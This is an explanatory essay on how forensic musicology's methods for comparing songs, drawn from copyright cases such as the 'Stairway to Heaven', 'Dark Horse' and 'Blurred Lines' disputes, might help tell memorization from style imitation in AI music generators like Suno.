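# Telling Memorization from Style Imitation in AI Music Models with Forensic Musicology

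## Copying, memorization and style in music

AI music generators turn a short written request, with or without lyrics, into a finished recording, including singing. Suno, which sells access to one such generator, has said that more than 100 million people have used its service, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artist’s proposed class action against Suno*. In response to a copyright suit by Universal and Sony, Suno (2026) admitted that it trained its model on tens of millions of recordings and took audio from YouTube for that purpose.

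AI music models often give users a new song in a familiar style, and occasionally one that already exists. *Memorization* means that a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, hold enough of a particular training song for the model to reproduce all or a substantial part of it. *Regurgitation* is output that reproduces all or part of a training song. Regurgitation is evidence of memorization, but a model can also have memorized a song that nobody has yet prompted it to produce. *Style imitation* is output that shares a genre, a sound, a vocal manner or typical devices with existing music without copying any particular song.

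Courts had to separate copying from shared style long before AI music models existed. On musical questions, they hear from forensic musicologists, experts who analyze music for copyright disputes. Whether these experts' methods also work for neural networks depends on a few basic distinctions, which a nursery rhyme can illustrate.

### One tune, four cases

The melody of a song is its succession of pitches. In C major, the first line of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" runs C C G G A A G, F F E E D D C. Rhythm is the pattern of long and short notes, which here is six equal notes and one twice as long, then the same again. Harmony is the chords that sound under the melody, here C, F and C for the first seven notes and F, C, G and C for the rest. Form is the order of the sections. This song has an opening line, a different middle ("Up above the world so high") and the opening line again. Timbre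 is the quality of sound that makes a music box and an electric guitar differ when both play the same G.

The tune is more than two hundred years old and free for anyone to use, so imagine that a singer, Anna, wrote it last year and recorded it with a piano. Other people then released music that resembles hers.

A producer takes four seconds from Anna's recording, slows them down and adds drums. The new track contains her actual voice and piano, so it copies the recording. Musicians call the borrowed snippet a sample. Detecting a sample is mostly an audio problem and is sometimes easy. In *What does a forensic musicologist do?*, the forensic musicologist McBrearty (2023) describes correcting the speed and pitch of two clips and then checking whether they cancel each other out, as identical audio will.

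A metal band learns Anna's song by ear and records it on distorted guitars at twice the speed. Their version contains no sound from her recording and has a very different timbre, but the notes are still C C G G A A G, and anyone who knows her song will recognize it. The band has copied the composition but not the recording.

Another songwriter sets a completely different melody over Anna's chords, C, F and G. These are the most common chords in the key, and many hymns, folk songs and rock songs use few others. McBrearty counts chords, scales, cadences and forms among the building blocks of music, which any author may use. A match in such material is weak evidence of copying, because the songwriter could have learned it from many other songs.

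A toy company commissions a lullaby with a soft female voice, a piano, a slow pulse and a simple tune that has lots of repeated notes. It would fit next to Anna's song on a playlist, but its melody, chords and words are all new, so it shares her style without copying her song.

Overall resemblance is a poor indicator of copying here. A listener who didn't know the tune would probably think the lullaby sounds more like Anna's record than the metal version does, even though only the metal band copied her song. An automatic measure that responds mainly to timbre and tempo will also rate the lullaby as more similar.

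### What the law protects

Copyright treats a musical composition and a recording of it as separate works, often with different owners, typically a publisher and a record label. The composition is the musical work itself, including its melody, harmony, rhythm and form. The recording is one fixed performance of it. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Sound Recordings*, copyright in a recording covers a "particular series of sounds" and generally extends to the performance and to the production or engineering.

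In the United States the recording right is unusually narrow. Section 114(b) of the Copyright Act (17 U.S.C. 114(b)) gives the owner control over copies that recapture the actual sounds on the recording, and over new versions that rearrange, remix or alter those sounds. It excludes any other recording that "consists entirely of an independent fixation of other sounds", however closely those sounds imitate the original. So a soundalike singer may copy Anna's phrasing exactly without infringing her recording, though the imitation may still infringe the composition. McBrearty describes artists who re-create a sample with their own musicians to avoid paying the record company, and who usually still need a license from the songwriter. Lawyers still dispute whether a snippet sampled from an actual recording can be too trivial to infringe, as the University of Oregon's *Sampling and Sound Recording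 Copyrights* explains.

A federal trial court, the Southern District of New York (2025), applied the rule to AI in *Lehrman v. Lovo*. Two voice actors had sued Lovo, whose software could speak any text in clones of their voices. The judge dismissed the copyright claim over the outputs because section 114(b) does not prohibit new speech in an imitated voice, and copyright does not protect a voice as such. But the judge let the actors proceed with a claim under a New York statute against the commercial use of a person's voice.

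The country singer Tony Justice sued Suno on behalf of independent artists. In reply, Suno (2025) argued that its model generates only new sounds, so no output contains a sample or can infringe a recording in the training set, even if the two sound identical. This follows from the statute for ordinary soundalikes but is less secure for near-perfect reproductions. The judge in the Lovo case expressly left aside models that generate a perfect copy from scratch, and cited an older ruling that converting a CD into MP3 files is copying even though the files differ slightly from the disc. That leaves open whether regenerating a memorized recording counts as imitating it or copying it.

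Universal and Sony do not appear to allege that Suno's outputs infringe their recordings, as Suno notes in its answer to their complaint. They cite outputs that mimic their recordings as evidence that Suno trained on those recordings, an inference that Suno denies.

Copyright does not protect style as such. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* treats this as settled, but adds that replicating a "style" may sometimes capture protectable expression. If "Anna's style" means her signature riff, for example, imitating it means copying her notes. The Office also thinks that stylistic imitation can damage the market for an artist's work, and that courts should weigh this damage when they decide whether training was fair use, the American doctrine that excuses some unlicensed copying. It concedes that this is uncharted territory. The argument concerns copying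 during training, so it would not make the lullaby a copy of Anna's song.

### How a music generator works

Digital audio is a list of numbers, tens of thousands for each second of sound, and predicting them one at a time is slow, so music generators compress the audio before they learn from it. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) traces most current systems to two designs that were in place by 2023. In the token design, a neural audio codec turns a recording into audio tokens, a sequence of codes from a fixed vocabulary that is roughly a hundred times shorter than the original list. A transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, then learns to predict each token from the ones before it. The training program adjusts the network's parameters slightly to make the actual next token more likely, and repeats this across the whole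 collection. In latent diffusion, the compressed form is a set of continuous values instead of codes. The training program adds random noise to these values, and the network learns to remove it. Many newer systems combine the designs, using a language model to plan the song and a diffusion model to render the sound.

Suno users can write a prompt that specifies a genre, lyrics, themes and a story direction, and a generator converts such text into numbers that steer the network. A transformer then produces the song token by token, choosing each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed, while a diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps. Engineers call this process sampling, which is unrelated to the samples that producers take from records. Because of the randomness, one prompt can yield many different songs, and Suno's website returns two for each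 request. A prompt can also contain music, as in Suno's "Covers" feature, which makes a new version of an audio file that the user uploads. The public can use the model only through a product with filters, and Suno describes guardrails against outputs that sound too much like any given training recording. If a tester fails to reproduce a recording through the website, the result therefore reflects both the model and the guardrails.

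Training does not separate learning a style from learning a song. Stober and Dornis (2025), in *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law*, describe the aim of generative training as approximating the probability distribution of the training data, so that the outputs resemble that data. The degree of resemblance can vary widely. A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, whose account the U.S. Copyright Office uses to reconcile the two sides of the debate, argue that the patterns a model learns can be highly abstract, highly specific or anywhere in between, and that a specific enough pattern is the memorized data itself.

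After the opening C C G G of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", a model that has learned the patterns of children's songs would spread its probability over several plausible next notes, while a model that has memorized the tune would put nearly all of it on A. The Copyright Office describes a similar test with text, in which researchers gave Meta's language model Llama 3 the opening of the linguist Noam Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". After "Colorless", the model assigned "green" a probability of 20 percent, and every later word got more than 90 percent. How often models memorize is disputed. Google told the Office that a model contains no copy of its training data, while OpenAI accepted that memorization occurs but called it a rare bug.

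### Two questions with independent answers

Forensic musicologists such as McBrearty compare a Song A with a later Song B. McBrearty asks whether the similarities probably came from copying rather than from coincidence or independent creation, and whether the shared material is substantial and original enough for Song A's owner to have a claim to it. He listens, writes out the relevant parts in notation, lines them up on parallel staves and searches earlier music for the same material. If a case goes to court, he explains his findings, and the court applies its own legal tests of similarity to decide whether there was infringement. Much of this work never goes to court, because advertisers and film producers hire him to check tracks before release.

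A memorization test instead examines a model's parameters, and it does not require a Song B. The two inquiries can reach opposite answers, in either direction.

Suppose a user uploads Anna's recording to a tool like Covers, gets past its ownership checks, and receives a jazz version with her melody intact. A musicologist would immediately find copying. But the user supplied the melody in the prompt, so the output isn't evidence of memorization, and Anna's song may never have been in the training data.

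Suppose a model has memorized "Johnny B. Goode", so that the right prompt makes it reproduce Chuck Berry's song. If a user asks the same model for a lullaby, a musicologist who compares the lullaby with "Johnny B. Goode" will find no match, and could get the same result from a thousand other outputs, even though the song is stored in the model's parameters. The Munich Regional Court treated storage and output separately in July 2026, when it ruled largely for the German collecting society GEMA against Suno in a judgment that is not final. According to the law firm CMS, the court found that storing protected songs in the model was one infringement and giving them to users through outputs was another.

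American judges have begun to see copyright cases in which the plaintiff identifies no output that copies their own songs. Justice's amended complaint against Suno identifies none, but cites about 100 outputs that replicate or resemble songs by other people. In August 2026, Judge F. Dennis Saylor let the claim over outputs proceed, finding it plausible that the model had also produced copies of the plaintiffs' songs. According to *Justice v. Suno, Inc* (2026), a case summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, he also relied on the allegation that Suno built its model to mirror the songs it trains on, and on comments by Suno's chief executive that the model can replicate real artists' vocals and songs.

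In *Another Suno Case Without a “Song B” In It*, McBrearty (2026) objected to inferring that a model has memorized obscure songs because it has memorized famous ones. "Johnny B. Goode" reaches a model through covers, live versions, karaoke tracks and lesson videos, which all repeat the same song. An independent country record may appear in the data only rarely. Research on other kinds of models partly supports him, since the U.S. Copyright Office lists duplicates in the training data among the influences on memorization. But the Office also lists whether an example is an outlier, and a model may memorize an unusual item because nothing else in the data resembles it. Obscurity makes it less likely that a model memorized Justice's songs, but it doesn't show whether any particular one was memorized.

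In May 2026, Judge Hellerstein in New York dismissed Justice's parallel claim over the outputs of Udio, a rival generator, because the complaint lacked specific allegations, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Uncharted Labs wins dismissal of two claims in copyright suit* (2026). He gave Justice thirty days to add some.

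## Comparing two songs as a forensic musicologist does

When a plaintiff can point to a particular Song B, the case depends on comparing two songs, and each side normally hires a musicologist to do it. Lawyers first establish that the later songwriter could have heard the earlier song. The musicologist then does the transcribing, aligning and searching that McBrearty describes, sets aside whatever is commonplace, and weighs the rest. Some of this is measurement, on which two competent musicians would agree, but the rest is judgment, and most of the famous disputes have been about the judgments.

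### What the court needs to know

American courts split the legal question in two, following *Arnstein v. Porter*, a 1946 decision in which the songwriter Ira Arnstein accused Cole Porter of plagiarism. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, first asked whether Porter had copied from Arnstein at all, which lawyers now call copying in fact. Only if he had would it matter whether he took enough to count as improper appropriation. Experts could analyze the music to help decide copying in fact, but improper appropriation depended on how ordinary listeners heard it. The test, as quoted in the legal publisher Justia's notes on a later case, was whether the defendant took "so much of what is pleasing to the ears of lay listeners" that he wrongfully appropriated something belonging to the plaintiff.

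Plaintiffs rarely have direct evidence of copying. They usually prove it by showing that the defendant had access, meaning an opportunity to hear the earlier song, and that copying explains the similarities better than coincidence does. The *Arnstein* judges also allowed a plaintiff to prove copying without proof of access when the similarities are so striking that they rule out independent creation.

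*Selle v. Gibb* (1984), from the appeals court that covers Illinois, shows how much that demands. Ronald Selle had played his song "Let It End" a few times around Chicago and mailed it to eleven publishers. He sued the Bee Gees over "How Deep Is Your Love". His expert testified that 24 of the 34 notes in the opening of Selle's song matched the Bee Gees' song in pitch and position, and that the two songs could not have been written independently. The jury believed him, but the trial judge threw out the verdict. The appeals court agreed with the judge because Selle could only speculate that his tape had reached the Bee Gees, and his expert had not ruled out a common earlier source. The expert had measured the matching notes, but his claim that independent composition was impossible was a judgment. It is hard to know how strongly 24 matches out of 34 support that claim without knowing how often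 unrelated pop songs match that well.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has its own two-part test for improper appropriation, which eleven of its judges restated in *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020). The extrinsic part compares specific, objective features of the two works, usually with the help of experts, and counts only protected material. The intrinsic part depends on whether an ordinary reasonable listener would find the expression similar without an expert's help. A plaintiff must pass both. Judges often decide the extrinsic part themselves but are very reluctant to disturb a jury's view on the intrinsic part, so a claim can fail on the expert comparison before a jury considers the listener's impression.

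The *Skidmore* judges complained that lawyers use "substantial similarity" for both copying in fact and improper appropriation, although the two need different evidence. Similarities in unprotected material can help to show copying in fact but not improper appropriation, which requires similarities in protected expression.

A memorization test is closer to the legal question of copying in fact than to the question of whether the copying was unlawful. Suppose a model reproduces a two-hundred-year-old hymn along with a misprint that occurs in only one hymnal. Nobody could sue over the hymn because it is in the public domain, but the misprint would be excellent evidence that the model had memorized that version. A musicologist who began by filtering out public-domain material would lose this evidence.

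### Access

In *Skidmore*, the trustee for Randy Wolfe, the guitarist of the band Spirit, claimed that Led Zeppelin had taken the opening of "Stairway to Heaven" from Wolfe's instrumental "Taurus". The two bands had played at the same venue at least three times between 1968 and 1970, and Led Zeppelin had performed a cover of another Spirit song. On the witness stand, Led Zeppelin's guitarist Jimmy Page admitted that he owned the album with "Taurus" on it but denied knowing the piece. The jury found that he and the singer Robert Plant had access to it. The concerts and the album are matters of record, and judging whether they gave the band a reasonable opportunity to hear the song doesn't require a musicologist.

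A songwriter can sincerely deny copying a song and still have copied it subconsciously. In *Williams v. Gaye* (2018), the "Blurred Lines" case, two of the three Ninth Circuit judges approved a jury instruction that copying did not have to be conscious.

For decades the Ninth Circuit also applied the inverse ratio rule, under which strong proof of access lowered the amount of similarity a plaintiff had to show. It first adopted the rule in 1977, applied it unevenly afterwards, and abolished it in *Skidmore*. The judges reasoned that, taken to its extreme, the rule would impose liability on someone who had complete access to a song and wrote nothing like it. The rule also favored the owners of popular works, which are widely accessible, and streaming had made access trivial to prove for almost any work. Nobody had established how much a given amount of access should lower the required similarity.

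The rule has a sensible basis. If two songs are moderately similar, copying is more likely if the second songwriter owned the record than if he had no way to hear it, and the judges kept access as circumstantial evidence of copying in fact. But hearing a song more often can't turn a small borrowing into a large one. The same reasoning applies to music generators. Given how much music Suno admits to training on, access will often be easy to prove in a claim over a commercially released song, so the claim will depend almost entirely on similarity.

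### Writing the songs down

Before transcribing anything, the musicologist has to know what the protected work consists of. For songs registered under the 1909 Copyright Act, which applied until 1978, the Second and Ninth Circuits now limit protection to the sheet music deposited with the Copyright Office. The deposit for "Taurus" is a single page. The deposit for Marvin Gaye's "Got to Give It Up" is six pages handwritten by an unidentified transcriber, because Gaye did not write or fluently read music.

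Sheet music can leave out much of what a listener hears, and experts disagree about how to fill the gaps. In the Second Circuit's *Structured Asset Sales, LLC v. Sheeran* (2024), a company with a share in the royalties from Marvin Gaye's "Let's Get It On" claimed that Ed Sheeran had copied the song in "Thinking Out Loud". Its expert, John Covach, inferred a bass line from the printed chord symbols, E♭, G minor, A♭ and B♭7. The most obvious choice for a bassist is the root of each chord, which gives E♭, G, A♭, B♭, and that line matched both Gaye's recording and Sheeran's song. The trial judge excluded the bass line because it does not appear in the sheet music, and the appeals court agreed. According to Justia's summary, the appeals court also reasoned that if the bass line follows so obviously from the chords, adding it to them contributes nothing original.

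Both experts in the "Blurred Lines" trial departed from what was written in the sheet music. Judith Finell, who testified for Gaye's family, conceded that the notes of a backing vocal she called "Theme X" were not written there, but argued that they were implied. Sandy Wilbur, who testified for the writers of "Blurred Lines", recorded her own version of the sheet music and left out the bass line where she knew it would clash with the chords, although it was written to continue.

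For newer songs the owner can deposit a recording, and the expert transcribes from audio. The expert can measure the pitch and length of a synthesizer note, but must judge which sounds belong to the tune. In *Swirsky v. Carey* (2004), a dispute over a Mariah Carey chorus, an expert left out notes that he considered ornamental. The trial judge held this against him, but the Ninth Circuit found nothing inherently unsound in the method. That seems right, since a singer's slides and turns vary from one performance to the next, but the method gives each side's expert some room to choose the transcription that suits the client.

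### Lining them up and comparing

The same tune has different notes in different keys, so musicologists number the notes by their place in the scale. In C major, C is 1, D is 2 and so on up to B, which is 7. The first line of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" becomes 1 1 5 5 6 6 5, 4 4 3 3 2 2 1. If the metal band plays Anna's song in E instead of C, the numbers stay the same even though every note changes.

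Musicologists also use arithmetic to adjust for tempo, because they compare how long each note lasts relative to the others. Lawrence Ferrara, Led Zeppelin's expert, halved every note length in "Taurus" to set it beside "Stairway to Heaven".

The comparison also yields facts, but the expert chooses which ones to collect. The trustee's expert in *Skidmore*, Alexander Stewart, found five kinds of similarity. Both openings have a line that descends chromatically, meaning by the smallest steps on the piano, and both lines skip the note E and return to A. The notes of these lines have the same durations. Both pieces contain the note pairs A–B, B–C and C–F♯, and both move in steady eighth notes. Certain pitches also appear in the same proportions.

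Ferrara could accept most of this and still argue that the melodies were different. He answered that the pairs sit among different notes in each song, much as "crab" and "absent" both contain "ab". He also gave little weight to similar proportions of pitches, since different melodies can use the same pitches, just as "senator" and "treason" use the same letters.

Ferrara's word games show why the choice of unit matters. A comparison that ignores order, or that cuts melodies into pairs, will produce matches between many songs. Longer units produce fewer matches, but each is stronger evidence. No rule determines which unit to use, so the jury had to decide between the experts, and it found that the songs were not extrinsically similar.

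Harmony raises a related difficulty, because two songs that share chords will fit together even if neither borrowed from the other. Ingrid Monson, a Harvard professor who testified for the Gaye family, played the jury mash-ups that put Gaye's singing over the "Blurred Lines" accompaniment and the reverse. She took their fit as a sign of shared harmony and melody. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, who dissented in *Williams*, noted that the "Blurred Lines" writers had wanted to show a video in which a comedy group sings 38 pop songs over one sequence of four chords. "Blurred Lines" uses the first two of the four. The trial judge allowed the mash-ups but not the video, so the jurors didn't hear how many other songs would have fitted as well.

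Structure is the easiest feature to write down, but it is usually the weakest evidence of copying. The opening of "Stairway to Heaven" runs AABABAA, where each letter stands for a section, and "Taurus" runs AABAAB. Many songs alternate two sections in similar ways.

### Prior art and filtration

The musicologist next looks for the shared material in earlier music. Finding it makes copying a less likely explanation, because both songwriters may have taken the phrase from an older source or from common habit. It can also help the defense argue that the phrase isn't protected, but only if the phrase is shown to be commonplace. American law does not require a tune to be new, only that its author created it independently and with a little creativity, so an author can still hold the copyright if the same phrase appears in an obscure earlier song the author never heard.

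A search can show that a pattern is commonplace by finding earlier examples, but it can't establish uniqueness beyond the music the expert searched. The trustee's lawyer in *Skidmore* told the jury that in all of music history only "Taurus" and "Stairway to Heaven" had a descending line of this kind that skips the E, but nobody has searched all of music history. Courts have not said how many earlier examples make a phrase commonplace, although researchers have begun to estimate how often phrases occur, using large collections of melodies.

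Filtration applies legal categories to the musicologist's findings. In *Skidmore*, the Ninth Circuit approved a jury instruction that put descending chromatic scales, arpeggios (chords played one note at a time) and short sequences of three notes outside copyright. Chord progressions are also unprotected, as are the conventions of a genre, under the doctrine of *scènes à faire*. A musicologist can testify that a device is common in soul music or heavy metal, which is close to a factual matter, but whether it is common enough to be free for anyone to use is a legal judgment. Neither conclusion settles whether the defendant copied the device.

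### Weighing what is left

Very little may remain after filtration, and courts then look at its length, its distinctiveness and its place in the song. Three notes are too few to protect. With twelve pitches, there are only 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728 sequences of three, and Nguyen observed that few of those would be useful in a composition. The Ninth Circuit once refused protection to a common four-note sequence, but in *Swirsky* it declined to rule that seven notes are too short. Place matters because a jury may find substantial similarity from a small copied part if that part is qualitatively important to the song, as when it is the part everyone remembers.

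Common elements can also be protected together as an original "selection and arrangement", just as a melody can be protected even though nobody owns its individual notes. The Ninth Circuit requires the elements to be numerous enough, and their arrangement original enough, for the combination to count as a work of authorship. In *Skidmore* the majority added that the elements must form "a coherent pattern, synthesis, or design", and that the second song must share that pattern, not just the elements. Otherwise two different novels would infringe each other by using some of the same words. Stewart had presented his five similarities as separate categories, and in the majority's view, listing unprotected elements did not make them protectable as a combination.

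Judge Sandra Ikuta, who dissented in part, thought this unfair to the trustee. His experts had testified that the rising and falling lines of "Taurus" combined into one original piece of music, but the trial judge never told the jurors that copyright can protect a combination of common elements.

Judge Paul Watford agreed with the result for a different reason. He reasoned that few chords would sound pleasant with the descending chromatic scale in A minor that Wolfe had chosen, and that a choice from so narrow a range gets only a "thin" copyright, which protects against virtually identical copies. Because the two openings have plainly different melodies, he thought no jury instruction could have saved the claim. The majority declined to recognize virtual identity as a separate standard but accepted that a narrower range of choices requires more overlap, so the two positions may be close in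 practice. Both depend on an estimate of how many good alternatives the composer had, which nobody in the case calculated.

### "Dark Horse", note by note

The Ninth Circuit's *Gray v. Hudson* (2022) puts the procedure to work on a phrase short enough to print. Marcus Gray, a Christian hip-hop artist who performs as Flame, released "Joyful Noise" with two co-writers in 2008. Katy Perry, whose legal name is Katheryn Hudson, made "Dark Horse" with a team of writers and producers in 2013. Each song has an ostinato, a short instrumental figure that keeps repeating. Both figures use the minor scale, in different keys, and all their notes are equally long. The slides between notes in "Joyful Noise" dropped out of the comparison as embellishment. In scale numbers, the figures look like this:

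| Note | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dark Horse" | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| "Joyful Noise", first half | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| "Joyful Noise", second half | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Transposed to A minor, the "Dark Horse" figure is C C C C B B A E. Its first six notes match those in the other song's figure, and its last two differ. Neither side disputed this.

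The plaintiffs' musicologist, Todd Decker, found five or six points of similarity: the figure's length, rhythm, scale degrees, melodic shape, timbre, and placement in the mix. He acknowledged that no single similarity would have been enough for him and that he relied on the combination.

Ferrara, this time working for Perry's side, pointed out that the endings differ, since "Dark Horse" leaps from 1 to 5 where "Joyful Noise" steps from 2 to 1. He also cited prior art. "Jolly Old Saint Nicholas" contains the same 3-3-3-3-2-2. "Merrily We Roll Along", which shares its tune with "Mary Had a Little Lamb", has 3-3-3-2-2 with the third note held twice as long, so it moves down at the same moment. Three more recent pieces go from 3 to 2 to 1 in an even rhythm, and one of them was by Lukasz Gottwald, known as Dr. Luke, a co-writer of "Dark Horse". A songwriter who has used a pattern before could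 easily arrive at it again without copying.

The jury found for Gray and his co-writers. It concluded that Perry's team had a reasonable opportunity to hear "Joyful Noise", which had millions of views on YouTube and MySpace, and that the songs shared substantially similar protected expression. It awarded 22.5 percent of the defendants' net profits, about $2.8 million. The trial judge set the verdict aside, and the Ninth Circuit affirmed her decision after going through Decker's list.

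- **Length.** Decker himself had said that phrases of this kind characteristically last eight beats.
- **Rhythm.** He thought completely even rhythms uncommon in popular music, but also testified that they were a simple choice which no composer was entitled to monopolize.
- **Timbre.** Decker described both synthesizers as artificial, high and "pingy". The choice of instrument belongs to the performance or recording, and the plaintiffs had sued only over the composition. No one can own the sound of a synthesizer any more than the sound of a trombone.
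- **Placement in the mix.** Both figures begin in relative isolation, a similarity that the judges considered too abstract to protect.
- **Pitches.** The judges distinguished a melody from a bare sequence of pitches without rhythm. An eight-note melody may have protection, but the Copyright Office gives an eight-note pitch sequence as an example of something that does not.
- **Melodic shape.** Decker explained that 3 wants to move to 2, and 2 to 1, the home note. The judges took this as a description of how popular music generally works, and the two old tunes as confirmation, even though those are in major and the ostinatos in minor.

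The remaining question was whether the combination of elements could be protected. The songs shared the sequence 3-3-3-3-2-2 in a flat rhythm, which the judges called "a two-note snippet of a descending minor scale" with some notes repeated. They thought protecting it would come close to giving someone a monopoly on two-note sequences or on the minor scale itself, particularly because a composer has few choices when writing an eight-note repeating figure.

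This last step is the most debatable, because many good tunes look trivial when described the same way. The second phrase of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", 4 4 3 3 2 2 1, is also part of a descending scale with repeated notes, yet anyone would recognize it at once. It escapes being trivial only because it answers 1 1 5 5 6 6 5 in a longer and less predictable line. In *Gray* the court had six notes and could not look to a longer line, so the result seems right. But it depends more on how the judges chose to describe the music than on any fact about the music.

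Nobody gave a number for how common the phrase is, either. Some outside parties told the trial judge that they had found many similar tunes in music databases. She cited this material once, in passing, and the appeals court did not rely on it.

The appeals judges never decided whether Perry's team had copied "Joyful Noise", because copying unprotected material is legal. The reversal therefore left the jury's finding on access in place, and it is not evidence of independent creation. This matters for anyone using *Gray* as a model for a memorization test, because filtration turned a finding of infringement into a finding of no infringement without settling whether copying had occurred, which is what such a test is meant to determine.

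### Style in "Blurred Lines" and "Thinking Out Loud"

Musicologize's *Gray v. Perry (Dark Horse)*, an account by a forensic musicologist, calls the case a counterweight to *Williams v. Gaye*, since both juries found infringement but only the *Williams* verdict survived. Judge Milan Smith wrote both appeal opinions. The outcomes differed partly because of the music and partly because of a procedural motion.

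Pharrell Williams and Robin Thicke acknowledged that Gaye had inspired their song "Blurred Lines", the world's best-selling single of 2013. Finell told the court that the song had a "constellation" of eight similarities to "Got to Give It Up", including a signature phrase, the hooks, the bass melodies and the keyboard parts. Before trial, the judge filtered out several elements, among them the cowbell and hand percussion, which are only on Gaye's recording. The jury heard sound clips edited to match what the experts found in the sheet music.

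Finell testified that nearly every bar of "Blurred Lines" contained something similar to Gaye's song. Wilbur estimated that under 5 percent of the song contained allegedly similar elements. So wide a gap between two professionals comes from disagreement about what counts as similar rather than about the notes themselves. The jury sided with the Gayes, who ended up with about $5.3 million and half of the future songwriting and publishing revenue.

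The Ninth Circuit majority did not compare the songs in Williams and Thicke's appeal because the two had not asked for judgment as a matter of law before the case went to the jury. The court would therefore overturn the verdict only if there was no evidence for it at all, and the expert testimony was evidence. Perry's lawyers had filed the necessary motion, so the appeals court could examine the question afresh.

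Nguyen thought the majority had let the Gayes "accomplish what no one has before: copyright a musical style." She wrote that the songs differ in melody, harmony and rhythm, and that Finell had picked out short patterns while ignoring the music around them and their place in each song, like someone who finds two pointillist paintings alike because they share a few flecks of similar paint. Nobody disputed that these small similarities existed, so she thought judges could decide the only remaining question, whether the similarities were legally sufficient.

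The majority called her fears "unfounded hyperbole" and said its decision gives nobody a copyright in a style or "groove". It also objected that she was acting as both expert and juror, and that trial judges can't be expected to know musicology.

The majority and Nguyen agree that anyone may use a groove. They disagree over whether anything beyond the groove was left after filtration, and only Nguyen tried to find out. The majority is right that it did not declare style protected. But the verdict survived because of a missed motion, so it shouldn't set the threshold for a test that has to tell style imitation from copying.

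The *Sheeran* case is a more useful guide to what copyright protects, at least for harmony. Structured Asset Sales based its claim on the four chords of "Let's Get It On" and their harmonic rhythm (the timing of the chord changes), rather than on a shared melody. The rhythm is syncopated, so some chords arrive off the main beat. The trial judge, Louis Stanton, at first ruled that a jury should decide whether this combination was original. He reversed himself in May 2023, twelve days after a jury had cleared Sheeran in a parallel suit by other part-owners of the song. This time he held that a protected combination needs "numerous" elements, and that a commonplace chord progression plus a commonplace harmonic rhythm fell short.

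The Second Circuit affirmed the judgment for Sheeran. Well-known songs from before 1973 already paired this chord progression with this rhythm, and Structured Asset Sales had not rebutted the evidence. The judges also compared the songs as wholes and found different melodies and different words. They accepted that similar chords and timing may make two songs sound and feel similar, but did not think this was enough for infringement. Musicologize's *Structured Asset Sales v. Sheeran* likewise says that songwriters who use a common harmonic pattern do not infringe "even when the resemblance to an earlier song is obvious to the ear".

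## Checking how reliable the comparison is

The two experts in the "Blurred Lines" trial disagreed widely, which is a good reason to test any method of comparing songs on pairs for which somebody knows whether copying took place. A researcher can then count false alarms, where the method indicates copying that never happened, and misses, where it fails to detect copying that did happen.

Pairs of songs known to involve copying are hard to find because songwriters rarely admit to it. Researchers have mostly used decided court cases instead, and counted a method as right whenever it agreed with the court.

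### Two ways to score a melody

Percent melodic identity (PMI) is the simpler of the two best-known scores. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Music Copyright Infringement* (*FMA proceedings 2018*), Savage, Cronin and colleagues adapted it from software that geneticists use to align DNA sequences. Savage had first used it to trace how folk songs change.

The researcher transposes both melodies to the same key and drops the rhythm by treating all notes as equally long. The software aligns the two sequences, leaving gaps where one melody has notes that the other lacks. The score is the number of matching notes, M, divided by the mean of the two melodies' lengths, L₁ and L₂:

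PMI = 100 × M / ((L₁ + L₂) / 2)

Suppose the guitarist in the metal band adds one passing note to Anna's opening. Her line is 1 1 5 5 6 6 5 and his is 1 1 5 5 6 7 6 5. If the software puts a gap in her line opposite the added 7, all seven of her notes match. The mean length is 7.5, so the PMI is 100 × 7 / 7.5, or 93 percent. Without the gap, his last two notes fall one place late, only the first five match, and the PMI drops to 67 percent. The researcher sets a penalty that controls how readily the software inserts gaps, and Savage and colleagues took their setting from earlier work on folk melodies.

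Their own example is George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord", which a judge found to be a subconscious copy of the Chiffons' "He's So Fine". In the first three phrases, nine notes match and the mean length is 14 notes, which gives 64 percent. Over the full melodies, the figure is 56 percent.

The same formula gives 75 percent for the "Dark Horse" and "Joyful Noise" figures, because six of their eight notes match. That is higher than the score for "My Sweet Lord", yet Harrison lost his case and Perry won hers. The formula doesn't account for how common the shared notes are.

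To calculate their score, Pendzich and Müllensiefen (2009) cut each melody into patterns of one to four successive intervals and weighted each pattern by its rarity in a large collection of songs. "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" contains both a repeated note followed by a leap of a fifth (C C G) and a repeated note followed by a step down (E E D). The first pattern weighs about ten times as much as the second because far fewer melodies contain it.

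To score two songs, they add up the weights of the patterns that both contain, then divide by that sum plus the weights of the patterns that only one contains. One variant leaves patterns found only in the defendant's song out of the divisor, so the score measures how much of the plaintiff's song appears in the defendant's. This is closer to the legal question, and the two researchers concluded that courts often use the plaintiff's song as the point of reference.

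### How often the scores agree with the courts

Both teams tested their scores on the same 20 American cases. The courts found infringement in seven and none in the other 13. According to Savage and colleagues, the best version of the rarity-weighted score matched the court's decision in 18 cases (90 percent). PMI matched it in 16 (80 percent) when they counted scores above 50 percent as infringement.

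As a baseline, someone who answered "no infringement" every time would agree with the court in 13 of the 20 cases, or 65 percent. PMI agreed in 16. With so few cases, that result is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 58 to 92 percent, so the sample can't establish that PMI does better than the baseline.

A second problem is that both teams chose the cutoff after seeing the verdicts. Pendzich and Müllensiefen define accuracy as the percentage correct at the best possible cutoff, which makes any method look more accurate than it is, particularly on a small sample. A fairer test would fix the cutoff on one set of cases and apply it to another.

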